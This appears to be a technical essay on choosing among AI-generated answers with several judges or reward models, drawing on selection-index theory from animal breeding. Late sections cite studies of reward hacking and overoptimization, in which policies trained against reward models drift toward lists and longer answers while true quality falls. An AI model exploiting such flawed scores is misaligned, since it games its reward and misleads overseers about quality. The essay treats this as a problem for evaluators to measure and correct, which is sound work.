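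A knockout tournament can also make the first cut when there are hundreds of candidates. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a method that uses one to reduce a pool of proofs, then has a model judge the rest more carefully. The method chose a correct proof half of the time, while a version without the extra computation never did. Because the two versions used different amounts of computation, the comparison can't show whether the staging helped.

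Some cascades judge each answer separately instead of choosing the best from a pool. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best rule for these cascades has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold on the weak check, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the strong check only on those in between. In best-of-n, by contrast, the strong check is most useful for the answers that score highest on the weak check, because the winner will come from among them.

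In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026) tested a related method on financial questions with one generated answer each. A small classifier decides whether to leave the answer alone, check it lightly or solve the problem again. For all six models tested, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than treating every answer the same way. Similarly, cascades in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* matched the best language-model judge on seven test panels at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost.

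Savings like these depend on which costs the developer counts. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports a test of a cascade on 1,319 school mathematics questions. A small model answered first, a separate run of that model rated its confidence, and a larger model took over when confidence was low. Leaving out the cost of the confidence ratings made the cascade appear to cut costs by a factor of 2.70. Counting only the cost of the run that produced the final answer overstated the savings by 32%.

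A cascade can easily cost less than its expensive judge, so it should also be compared with its cheap judge. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade that checks whether documents support a claim. The cheap verifier scored every claim and 29.9% were passed to a large language model. This cost 61 times as much as the cheap verifier alone and raised accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.36 to 4.86. The cascade seemed to accept fewer unsupported claims (19.2% compared with 23.2%), though one of the two statistical tests found no significant difference. A developer who is mainly worried about false approvals might still pay for the cascade, but one who wants the highest accuracy for a given budget should probably use the cheap verifier alone.

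## How well are the weights known?

The developer in the worked example knew how accurate both judges were and that their errors were independent. In practice, someone has to estimate the judges' accuracy and the correlation between their errors from a calibration sample, a set of candidates that experts have marked for quality. Expert marks are usually the most expensive scores, and none of the budgets above included them.

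Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. If a judge happened to give high scores to the answers that experts liked, its fitted weight is too high. The index then looks better on the sample than it is, and it does worse on new candidates than an index with the right weights.

Scores unrelated to the target can still appear to predict it. Visscher, in *Bias in multiple genetic correlation from half-sib designs*, gives the figures for 19 unrelated predictors. Fitted to 100 observations, they appear to explain 19% of the target's variance on average, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.44. With 400 observations, they still appear to explain almost 5%.

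### What a small sample costs

In the same paper as his proof, Cochran also calculated how much of the possible gain a fitted index achieves. The loss depends on the number of scores m, the number of labelled candidates n, and R, the accuracy the index would have with the right weights.

A rough formula reproduces his figures fairly well. Rescale the scores so that they are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, and do the same for the spread of quality. The squares of the right weights then add up to R². Each fitted weight has a random error with an average variance of v = (1 − R²)/(n − m − 2). These errors add about mv to the variance of the index but nothing, on average, to its covariance with quality, so

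**share of the possible gain ≈ R / √(R² + mv).**

The first two rows of this table are Cochran's figures for five scores. The other two come from the formula, whose results are within five percentage points of his.

| Labelled candidates | Share achieved, R = 0.5 | Share achieved, R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 26% |
| 30 | 80% | 56% |
| 100 | 93% | 80% |
| 300 | 98% | 92% |

Weak scores need many more labels, because the noise in the weights is about the same size while the weights themselves are smaller.

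With 10 labelled candidates and R = 0.5, the fitted index typically has an accuracy of about 0.8 on the calibration sample, but only a little over 0.2 on new candidates. A developer using it to choose the best of 16 answers would expect to gain 1.4 standard deviations of quality but would gain only 0.4.

An extra judge can't lower accuracy if the weights are right, but it can if they are fitted. Cochran considered a simplified case in which only one of several scores is useful. In small samples, keeping just the score that looked best gave more gain than fitting weights to all of them. The next table compares these rules for five uncorrelated scores with R = 0.5. The figures for the best-looking score are approximate and assume that the developer knows whether higher or lower is better on each score.

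| Rule | Only one score is useful | All five are equally useful |
|---|---|---|
| Index fitted on 10 candidates | 45% | 45% |
| Index fitted on 30 candidates | 80% | 80% |
| Best-looking score of five, 10 candidates | 64% | 45% |
| Best-looking score of five, 30 candidates | 93% | 45% |
| Plain average of all five | 45% | 100% |

Each simple rule does very well in one column and badly in the other. A developer with few labels therefore has to choose between them based on some prior idea of what the scores are like. Five runs of one judge clearly belong in the last column, so they can be averaged without any labels. A mixed collection of old and new reward models may be closer to the first column.

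### Errors in breeders' indices

Breeders have a harder estimation problem than Cochran's, since they can't observe genetic values even in a calibration sample. Sales and Hill (1976), in *Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices 1*, distinguished the gain possible with the best index, the gain the breeder predicts and the gain the breeder's estimated index achieves. They looked first at an index for a single trait, which combines an animal's own record with those of its siblings. Errors in the estimates had little effect on the gain achieved, even when they were large. Data on 20 or so families could be enough to bring the average loss of gain below 1%.

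Gain changes slowly near the best weights, so small errors in a few weights barely reduce it. In the earlier example with judges A and B, the best weights were 3:1 and gave an accuracy of 0.756, while weights of 2:1 or 5:1 both give 0.750. Predictions of the gain are more sensitive to these errors.

*Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices. 2* (Sales and Hill, 1976) deals with adding a second trait to help improve the first. Breeders usually over-predict the benefit. If the second trait contains no useful information, including it causes a loss as large as the predicted gain, so a breeder who expects to gain 2% loses 2%. The loss from estimation is roughly a quarter of the squared coefficient of variation of the main trait's heritability estimate. For an estimate of 0.4, that is about 1.6% if the standard error is 0.1 and about 6% if it is 0.2.

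Visscher shows that an estimate can be very wrong without doing much harm. He simulated predicting how long dairy cows stay in the herd from 15 body traits, using data on 1,400 bulls with 33 daughters each. The traits actually explained 37% of the genetic variance in herd life, but the average estimate was 81%. An index combining this prediction with milk yield had an accuracy of 0.795, compared with 0.813 for the best possible index. The loss was small mainly because herd life had a low weight. But milk yield alone gave an accuracy of 0.785, so the body traits could have added only 3.6% to the gain, and estimation errors removed about two-thirds of that.

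Much of the overestimate came from samples whose estimated covariances were impossible. In 58% of the simulations, some combination of traits seemed to have a genetic variance outside the possible range, and Visscher's program adjusted the estimates until they were just valid. After this adjustment, the other traits usually appear to predict any one trait almost perfectly.

Breeders can also get impossible estimates by combining figures from different studies. *Adding gastrointestinal parasite resistance to the breeding objective in hair sheep* describes a five-trait index built this way. The index's genetic covariance matrix implied a negative variance for some weighted sum of the traits, which can lead to a predicted accuracy above 1. A developer who takes each judge's accuracy from a different benchmark runs the same risk.

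### Bending and the base index

In 1981 Hayes and Hill proposed a remedy that they called "bending". Breeders estimate G from two tables, B for variation between families and W for variation within them. Sampling errors exaggerate the differences between combinations of traits, so some look far more heritable than they are and others far less, and the fitted index favours the ones that were lucky. Bending shrinks these differences by replacing B with

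**B\* = (1 − γ)B + γcW,**

where c is the average ratio of between-family to within-family variation. With γ = 0 the estimates stay as they were. With γ = 1 every combination of traits has the same heritability, and the index weights become proportional to the importance weights a.

This extreme case is the base index, which J. S. Williams proposed in 1962. The breeder still has to know a. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa describe an index that avoids the need for a by favouring the most heritable combination of traits, but it is useful only if that combination is also worth having.

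Kumar, Burdon and Garrick, in *Impact of Errors of Estimating Multivariate Genetic Parameters on Selection Efficiency*, compared these methods in simulations with two to four traits and 15 individuals per family. On average, the fitted index achieved 70.9% of the possible gain when its weights were estimated from 25 families, and 95.3% when they were estimated from 200. The base index achieved 82.9% regardless of the number of families. It did better than the fitted index only in smaller samples, but with four traits and correlated environmental effects it was still slightly ahead at 100 families, or 1,500 individuals.

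A compromise did better than either. Kumar and colleagues moved each fitted weight part of the way towards the importance weight:

new weight = s × fitted weight + (1 − s) × importance weight.

The best value of s averaged 0.65 with 25 families, 0.75 with 50 and 0.91 with 200, and was lower with more traits. In one case with three traits and 50 families, this method achieved 85.6% of the possible gain and bending achieved 83.5%, both at their best settings. Bending achieved 78.2% with the value of γ that Hayes and Hill recommended for that sample size.

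The results at the best settings somewhat overstate what a breeder could achieve, because Kumar and colleagues chose those settings using the true covariances, which a breeder doesn't have. Predicted gain is no help in choosing s. It falls steadily as s moves away from 1, so it is always highest for the unadjusted weights, even when they are worse. Values of s based only on sample size still beat bending with fixed values of γ.

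The same idea should work for several judges of one quality, with the plain average replacing the importance weights. This is an inference from breeding, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to animals or trees.

Another option is to estimate G more accurately. In *Performance of penalized maximum likelihood in estimation of genetic covariances matrices*, Meyer (2011) notes that sampling variation increases dramatically with the number of traits. She tested methods that pull the estimate of G towards P, the covariances of the records, which are much better known. These methods substantially reduced the errors in small to moderate samples. AI developers are well placed to try something similar, because they can compute P from as many unlabelled answers as they like.

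Estimation errors don't always matter. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, simulated indices using either the true G or an estimate of it, and found no significant difference between the gains the two predicted. However, an estimated index can predict a large gain that selection on it doesn't achieve.

### Fitted weights for AI judges

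Cochran proved that the best rule is to rank answers by their expected quality given all the scores, but this rule can be the hardest to estimate. The direct method is to average the quality of labelled answers for each possible pattern of scores. Seven judges that each give a mark from 1 to 5 have 78,125 possible patterns, so most patterns would have no labelled answers.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules for panels of up to seven judges, using four benchmarks and five calibration-set sizes. The simpler rules had smaller errors in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. Tables became useful in an artificial data set where quality depended on a particular combination of six judges' outputs. There the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the sample contained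 all the patterns.

This is a good reason for a developer to start with something like a weighted sum. It doesn't show whether the weights should be fitted, because the simpler rules included plain means as well as fitted weights. *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports that weights learned from a small number of correct answers can make a group of language models outperform its best member. But plain voting can do that too, so the useful comparison would be between learned weights and equal ones.

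*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) seems to contradict Cochran's advice on discarding scores. Li used panels of 38 to 174 judges to predict which of two answers was better, after calibrating on half of each data set (between 175 and about 1,500 labelled pairs). Keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. On RewardBench 2, the average log loss was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with the top five. The full panel therefore gave the right answer a probability of roughly 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for the top five.

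This worked with so few labels partly because Li's method estimates one number for each judge, its accuracy, instead of fitting all the weights jointly. It also keeps each weight small until there is enough evidence. A judge that was right on two pairs out of three gets a weight of log(3/2) = 0.41, while one that was right on 200 out of 300 gets 0.69. The method ignores correlations between judges when it sets these weights, although a later step corrects overconfidence in the combined result.

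Li also judged the panels on the quality of their probabilities, whereas best-of-n only requires picking the best answer. Disagreement from weak judges helps produce good probabilities because it shows when to be unsure. Before the later correction, dropping weak judges could improve the panels' accuracy in Li's study, as Cochran's analysis would suggest.

A developer has to test the chosen rule on labels that played no part in choosing it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) sets the weights of its verifiers on 500 questions, freezes them and evaluates the result on 500 others. Zhu and colleagues recommend splitting the labels further, with one set for deciding which judges to consider first, one for fitting the rules and one for choosing between them.

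### Accuracy within a prompt

Weights estimated from a large calibration sample can still be wrong if they are based on the wrong correlation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

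The difference arises because some prompts tend to get good answers and others bad ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge can get a respectable overall correlation by giving lower scores on hard prompts, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

The gain formula uses a judge's accuracy among answers to one prompt. Perfect selection has an accuracy of 1, so a judge's accuracy should equal its share of the possible gain. Landesberg's results fit this quite well. On a smaller sample, five judges had within-prompt correlations of 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and achieved 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the possible gain. Their overall correlations were all higher, between 0.31 and 0.87.

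Easy comparisons also inflate the figures. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main data set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

Some of the judge's weakness came from how it reported scores. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge which was better raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. But with four answers and a strict limit on compute, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found judges less reliable at picking the best of several attempts by an AI agent than at comparing two, though picking from a larger group is harder even for an equally good judge.

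In a combined index, weights fitted to pooled data can favor the wrong judge. Suppose quality is the sum of a prompt effect with a variance of 4 and an answer effect with a variance of 1. Judge A's score is the prompt effect plus noise, and judge B's is the answer effect plus noise. Both noises vary from answer to answer and have a variance of 1. In the pooled data, A correlates with quality at 0.80 and B at only 0.32, and the fitted weights are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. But A is useless for choosing among answers to the same prompt. The fitted index has a within-prompt accuracy of 0.47, compared with 0.71 for B alone, so a developer who used the index instead of B would lose a third of the gain. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because these weights are already correct for predicting quality across prompts.

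The developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the expert marks before fitting. This requires marks for at least two answers to the same prompt. Marking four answers to each of 25 prompts gives 75 independent differences, whereas marking one answer to each of 100 prompts gives no information about within-prompt accuracy.

### Do cut-offs need fewer labels?

Staged selection can need very few labels because it can be done without estimating any weights. A developer can order the judges by price, use the budget to decide how many answers go on to each stage, and rank the finalists on the last judge's score alone. The developer still has to believe that each judge is better than chance and that the last one is the best.

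Ranking on the last score alone discards the information in the earlier scores. In Cochran's crop trial with fairly reliable plots, ranking on the second year alone reduced the gain by about 0.5%. By the rough formula above, fitting weights for the two years' results would lose about 3% with 10 labelled varieties and 0.6% with 30. Dropping the first score therefore makes sense when labels are very scarce and the last score is much better. When the two scores are about equally good, a plain average keeps most of the information and also needs no labels.

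The advantage shrinks once the developer starts tuning the stages. Ordering the judges by how informative they are requires labels, as Zhu and colleagues emphasise, and so does finding the best cut-offs. With five scores and ten possible cut-offs for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and the one that looks best on a small sample will do so partly by luck. Small errors in the cut-offs do little harm, however, just as with weights.

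A minimum standard is more demanding because it has to guarantee a level of quality. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that at most 1% of the answers that pass a safety cut-off are dangerous. Experts would have to check about 300 passing answers and find no dangerous ones. If they find one, they have to check more or raise the cut-off.

Staged selection also makes labels less informative if experts mark only the answers that pass the first stage. Those answers have similar first-stage scores, which makes the weight of that score hard to estimate. After a cut that keeps the top fifth, estimating the weight as precisely as without the cut would take about four and a half times as many labelled answers. This is another reason to have experts mark some of the rejected answers.

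## Do the scores share their errors?

Repeated measurements of one candidate often contain the same error. A cow with an old udder injury gives less milk in every lactation, so averaging her records does not remove the effect of the injury. The average is still a better guide to her breeding value than a single record, but each new record adds less than it would if the errors were independent.

*Deterministic Models for EBV*, Dekkers's course notes on estimated breeding values, divides each record on a cow into her breeding value, a permanent effect of her environment and a temporary effect that changes from record to record. Heritability, h², is the share of the variance in records that comes from breeding values. Repeatability, t, is the share that comes from breeding values and permanent effects together, and it equals the correlation between two records on the same cow.

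Averaging n records divides the temporary variance by n but leaves the rest alone. If a single record has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of t + (1 − t)/n, and its covariance with the breeding value is still h². The accuracy of the average therefore follows from

**accuracy² = n h² / [1 + (n − 1)t].**

With h² = 0.25 and t = 0.5, accuracy rises from 0.50 with one record to 0.58 with two and 0.63 with four. It never exceeds √(h²/t) = 0.71, because the permanent effects enter every record. Without those effects, four records would give 0.76, and accuracy would approach 1 as records accumulated.

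Real dairy figures are similar. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Description of National Genetic Evaluation Systems* (2018) gives US Holsteins an average heritability of 0.20 for milk yield and a repeatability of 0.55. With these values, accuracy is 0.45 after one lactation and 0.56 after five, the most the evaluation uses, and it could not exceed 0.60 however many lactations were recorded.

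Breeders get past such limits by adding records that aren't affected by the animal's own environment. A daughter's record tells them less than one of the animal's own, since she gets only half her genes from each parent. But a bull's daughters in different herds, with different mothers, share little except what they inherited from him. If h² is 0.25, 15 such daughters give an accuracy of 0.71, which is the most that any number of an animal's own records can give in the example, and 100 daughters give 0.93. Siblings can't replace daughters, because even 1,000 full siblings give an accuracy of only about 0.71, and 1,000 half siblings about 0.50, as Van der Werf calculates in *Principles of Estimation of Breeding Values*.

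A bull's daughters in the same herd share feed and management, so their records share errors. VanRaden and Tooker (2004), in *Effect of Herd by Sire Interaction Variance*, explain that US evaluations have given such daughters less weight since 1967. If the shared effects make up 7% of the variance in records and heritability is 0.25, the accuracy of a bull's evaluation cannot exceed 0.69 when all his daughters are in one herd, however many there are. The adjustment also offers some protection against a herd owner who gives one bull's daughters special treatment.

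Assuming too little shared error makes an evaluation look more reliable than it is. In *Effect of herd by sire interaction variance on genetic evaluations*, VanRaden and Tooker (2005) lowered the assumed share from 10% to 1%, and the calculated reliability (squared accuracy) of bulls' evaluations rose from 88.6% to 90.0%, although the records were the same.

### The effective number of judges

The same algebra applies to a panel of judges. Suppose J judges score the same quality, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J, whereas with independent errors it would be σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth

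**effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]**

independent judges, and this number never passes 1/ρ. In the example of the cow, a third of the error variance is permanent, so the errors of her records correlate at 1/3. Four records are worth two independent ones, and no number of records is worth more than three.

The next table assumes that each judge's error variance equals the variance of quality. A single judge then has an accuracy of 0.71, and picking its highest-scored answer out of 16 gains 1.25 standard deviations of quality.

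| Correlation between errors | Effective number of five judges | Accuracy of their average | Gain from the best of 16, five judges | Gain with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.40 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding four judges to the first raises the gain by only 9%. A developer could get the same improvement from a single judge by sampling 23 answers instead of 16. Ma and colleagues averaged five runs of one judge, and the errors of those runs seem to have been about this correlated, which would make the five runs equivalent to roughly 1.5 independent ones.

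Shared errors that raise or lower every answer to a prompt equally are harmless in best-of-n, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

### Why disagreement is a poor warning

A developer might hope to spot unreliable scores by checking where the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. Write each judge's error as c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is the judge's own. For a panel of J judges,

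- error variance of the average = var(c) + var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average. The common part moves every score by the same amount, so it does not affect disagreement.

Suppose two panels each have five judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1. In the first panel the errors are independent, so the judges' average has an error variance of 0.20 and their expected disagreement is 0.80. In the second panel, 80% of each judge's error variance is common to all five, so the average has an error variance of 0.84 and the expected disagreement is only 0.16. The first panel disagrees five times as much, yet its average has about a quarter of the error variance. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement misses answers that every judge overrates, because the judges agree on them.

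More analysis of the same scores can't show whether they share errors. If five judges all give higher scores to longer answers, longer answers may really be better, or the judges may all have the same bias. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any quantity that varies between answers to true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves all the scores unchanged, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. A sixth judge helps only if the developer has some reason to think that it lacks the bias.

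Breeders face the same problem with repeated records on one cow. They can estimate t from those records, but not how much of it is genetic. They can separate the genetic part from the rest only because they also have records on her relatives and know which genes and environments those relatives share with her.

An AI developer needs some outside measure of quality, such as expert marks, tests that run a program, or known answers to mathematics problems. The best index uses this measure to estimate G, the covariances of the scores with true quality. Shared errors affect P, the covariances among the scores, but not G, so the index's weights allow for them. If the developer instead guesses G from how well the judges agree, the index treats shared errors as quality.

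The outside measure has errors too, and these can look like errors that the judges share. Suppose five judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and a developer compares them with a stronger judge whose own independent errors have a variance of 0.5. Subtracting the stronger judge's score from each judge's score puts the stronger judge's error into all five calculated errors. The calculated errors then correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and the panel seems equivalent to 2.1 independent judges instead of five.

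Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures. The developer calculates the judges' errors once against each measure, then takes the covariances between the two sets of errors. If the two measures make unrelated errors, their noise drops out of the covariances. This worked almost perfectly in a simulation where the measures' errors were unrelated. Finding two suitable measures may be harder. Two outside judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer would need them most.

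An outside measure that shares the judges' errors misleads in the opposite direction. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against reward models, then evaluated them with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### How much error AI judges share

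Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at where shared errors come from. In 2023, for several model sizes and tasks, they pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task data. When used to choose among summaries, an ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model on 90% of prompts, according to the larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five from one pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single reward model. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more and made a better ensemble, although they had learned from the same preferences.

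The reward models in the more varied ensemble still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against this ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The individual reward models had similar effects when used alone, so averaging them could not prevent the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, training converges on whatever the average reward favours, including any bias in that average.

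Models from different companies share errors as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on the HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

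These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong at once, so they are not values of ρ. They may also overstate the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and because the best models will tend to agree on an answer that the answer key wrongly marks as incorrect.

A judge can also share errors with the model whose answers it judges. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were accepted whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. For best-of-n, this suggests that a judge closely related to the generating model will tend to miss that model's most common mistakes.

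In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ directly for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

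People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two answers, it was 1.99.

The majority vote of all nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On three other data sets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although Kohli needed the right answers to know which judge was best. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by error rates inferred from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. Weights that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain majority vote on another data set.

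Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Pairs from the same company correlated at about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all judges from different companies. Having the judges reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

### Accuracy or independence

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models and found even stronger correlations among the best judges. Each judge chose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. The first three columns of figures below are for RewardBench.

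| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote, RewardBench | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

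The leading models made few errors on RewardBench, but often made them on the same pairs. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models, so combining the two groups gave the highest effective number of judges, though not the highest accuracy on RewardBench. The effective number counts judges relative to the average judge in the same panel, so a panel equivalent to 1.41 very good judges can be more accurate than one equivalent to 3.83 mediocre judges. On the safety data, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel was the most accurate.

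With weights from the index equations, a weaker judge with independent errors can improve the combined score even when it would make an equal-weight average worse. Suppose judge A's error variance is half the variance in quality, which gives it an accuracy of 0.816. Adding an equally good judge whose errors correlate with A's at 0.8 raises the accuracy to 0.830. Adding a judge with four times A's error variance but independent errors raises it to 0.845 if A gets four times as much weight. With equal weights, the same pair has an accuracy of only 0.784, worse than A alone. The majority votes in the table also used equal weights, so the mixed panel could probably do better on RewardBench with unequal ones.

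An average correlation can hide important differences between panels. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors that affected only a small group of judges and found that the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which judges fail together and to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data.

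### An audit with five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested how much an ensemble of reward models helps in choosing among many answers. They tried all 31 possible combinations of five reward models, from single models to all five together. A very small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers used 200 problems to set up the methods and 120 for the final test. They checked the answers against the known solutions, so their measure of quality didn't depend on another model.

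Selecting answers by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Averaging had a clearer effect on overstatement, the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality. Overstatement fell by 0.107 on the audit's scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

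None of the other rules clearly beat the plain average, which found 12 correct answers in the 120 problems. The judge that had looked best in advance found 9. Three rules each found 13: taking the lowest score, subtracting an uncertainty penalty, and weighting the judges by their error covariances.

A difference of one problem is no evidence either way. The generating model got only about 3% of its answers right, and for most of the test problems none of the 32 answers was correct, so no judge could have picked a correct one. For the weighted rules, the interval runs from 1.7 points worse than the plain average to 4.2 points better, so weighting could still be a useful improvement. The audit also covers only one task and one generating model. It is reasonable evidence for averaging several judges, but it can't show that careful weighting is pointless.

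An earlier audit by the same researchers used open-ended scores instead of right and wrong answers. Four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single judge, the four reduced overstatement by a third for one generating model and by nearly half for another. But the gap in quality from the best available answer shrank by only 10% and 16%. The researchers measured quality with a separate judge, whose errors would make the panel's errors look more correlated than they were. They also compared only one panel with one judge, so the improvement may partly reflect which judges they picked.

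### What this means for a second stage

A breeder who selects young bulls on weight will pick some that are heavy only because they were well fed. Their calves in other herds do not get that feed, so selecting the bulls again on their calves' weights exposes the mistake. A second judge in an AI pipeline helps in this way only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Suppose two judges each have an error variance equal to the variance of quality. The first judge overrates the answers in the top tenth of its scores by an average of 1.24 standard deviations of quality. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it does not overrate these answers on average. If the errors correlate at 0.56, as they did for the three leading models on RewardBench, the second judge overrates them by an average of 0.69 standard deviations, so a fixed pass mark at the second stage is too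 lenient by that amount.

Ranking the survivors avoids the problem with the pass mark, but the second judge still adds less information when it shares errors with the first. The second score explains a further 17% of the original variance in quality if the two judges' errors are independent, but only a further 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The second judge costs the same in both cases, so when errors are shared, the savings that paid for it may be better spent elsewhere.

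The figures from Hossain and colleagues also indicate how many mistakes a second model would catch. Suppose one leading model compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the worse answer in eight of them. Another leading model, with the same accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56, would repeat about five of these mistakes and catch three. It would also wrongly contradict about three of the 92 correct choices. A small open-weight model would catch about four of the eight mistakes, because its errors are less closely related to the first model's, but it would contradict about 30 correct choices.

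Letting the small model overrule the leading one would therefore make the results much worse. Sending every disagreement between them to a human expert would catch one more mistake than using a second leading model, but the expert would have to check about 35 pairs instead of six. The best second stage would be accurate and make different errors from the first. For some tasks, a program's tests or a search for the cited source may come closer to this than another language model.

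A developer can compare possible second judges on answers that the first judge scored highly and experts marked as bad. The share of these answers that each candidate rejects measures how well it corrects the first judge's mistakes. The developer also needs some highly scored answers that experts marked as good, because a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

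## What happens when selection becomes very strict?

A breeder who keeps one animal in 20 is selecting strictly, but a developer who samples 10,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score is selecting 500 times as strictly. That answer's score is so far above the others that a pattern found among ordinary answers may not hold for it. Cochran warned in 1951 that gains from intense selection depend on the tails of the distributions. In AI systems, such strict selection can lead to overoptimization, in which quality falls while the score keeps rising.

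### What normal theory predicts

The highest of n normally distributed scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The true figure is a little lower, for example 3.24 instead of 3.72 for n = 1,000.

By the gain formula, the winner's quality grows in the same way as its score, multiplied by the accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.5, the best of 60,000 answers has a score 4.27 standard deviations above average and a quality 2.13 above. As n grows, the score overstates the winner's quality by a wider margin, but that quality never falls as long as the accuracy is positive.

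### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens in practice, using the GPT-3 models of the time. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues later also used a large reward model in place of human judges.

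As the researchers selected harder on a small model's scores, true quality, meaning the large model's score, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve fitted

**gain = d(a − bd)**,

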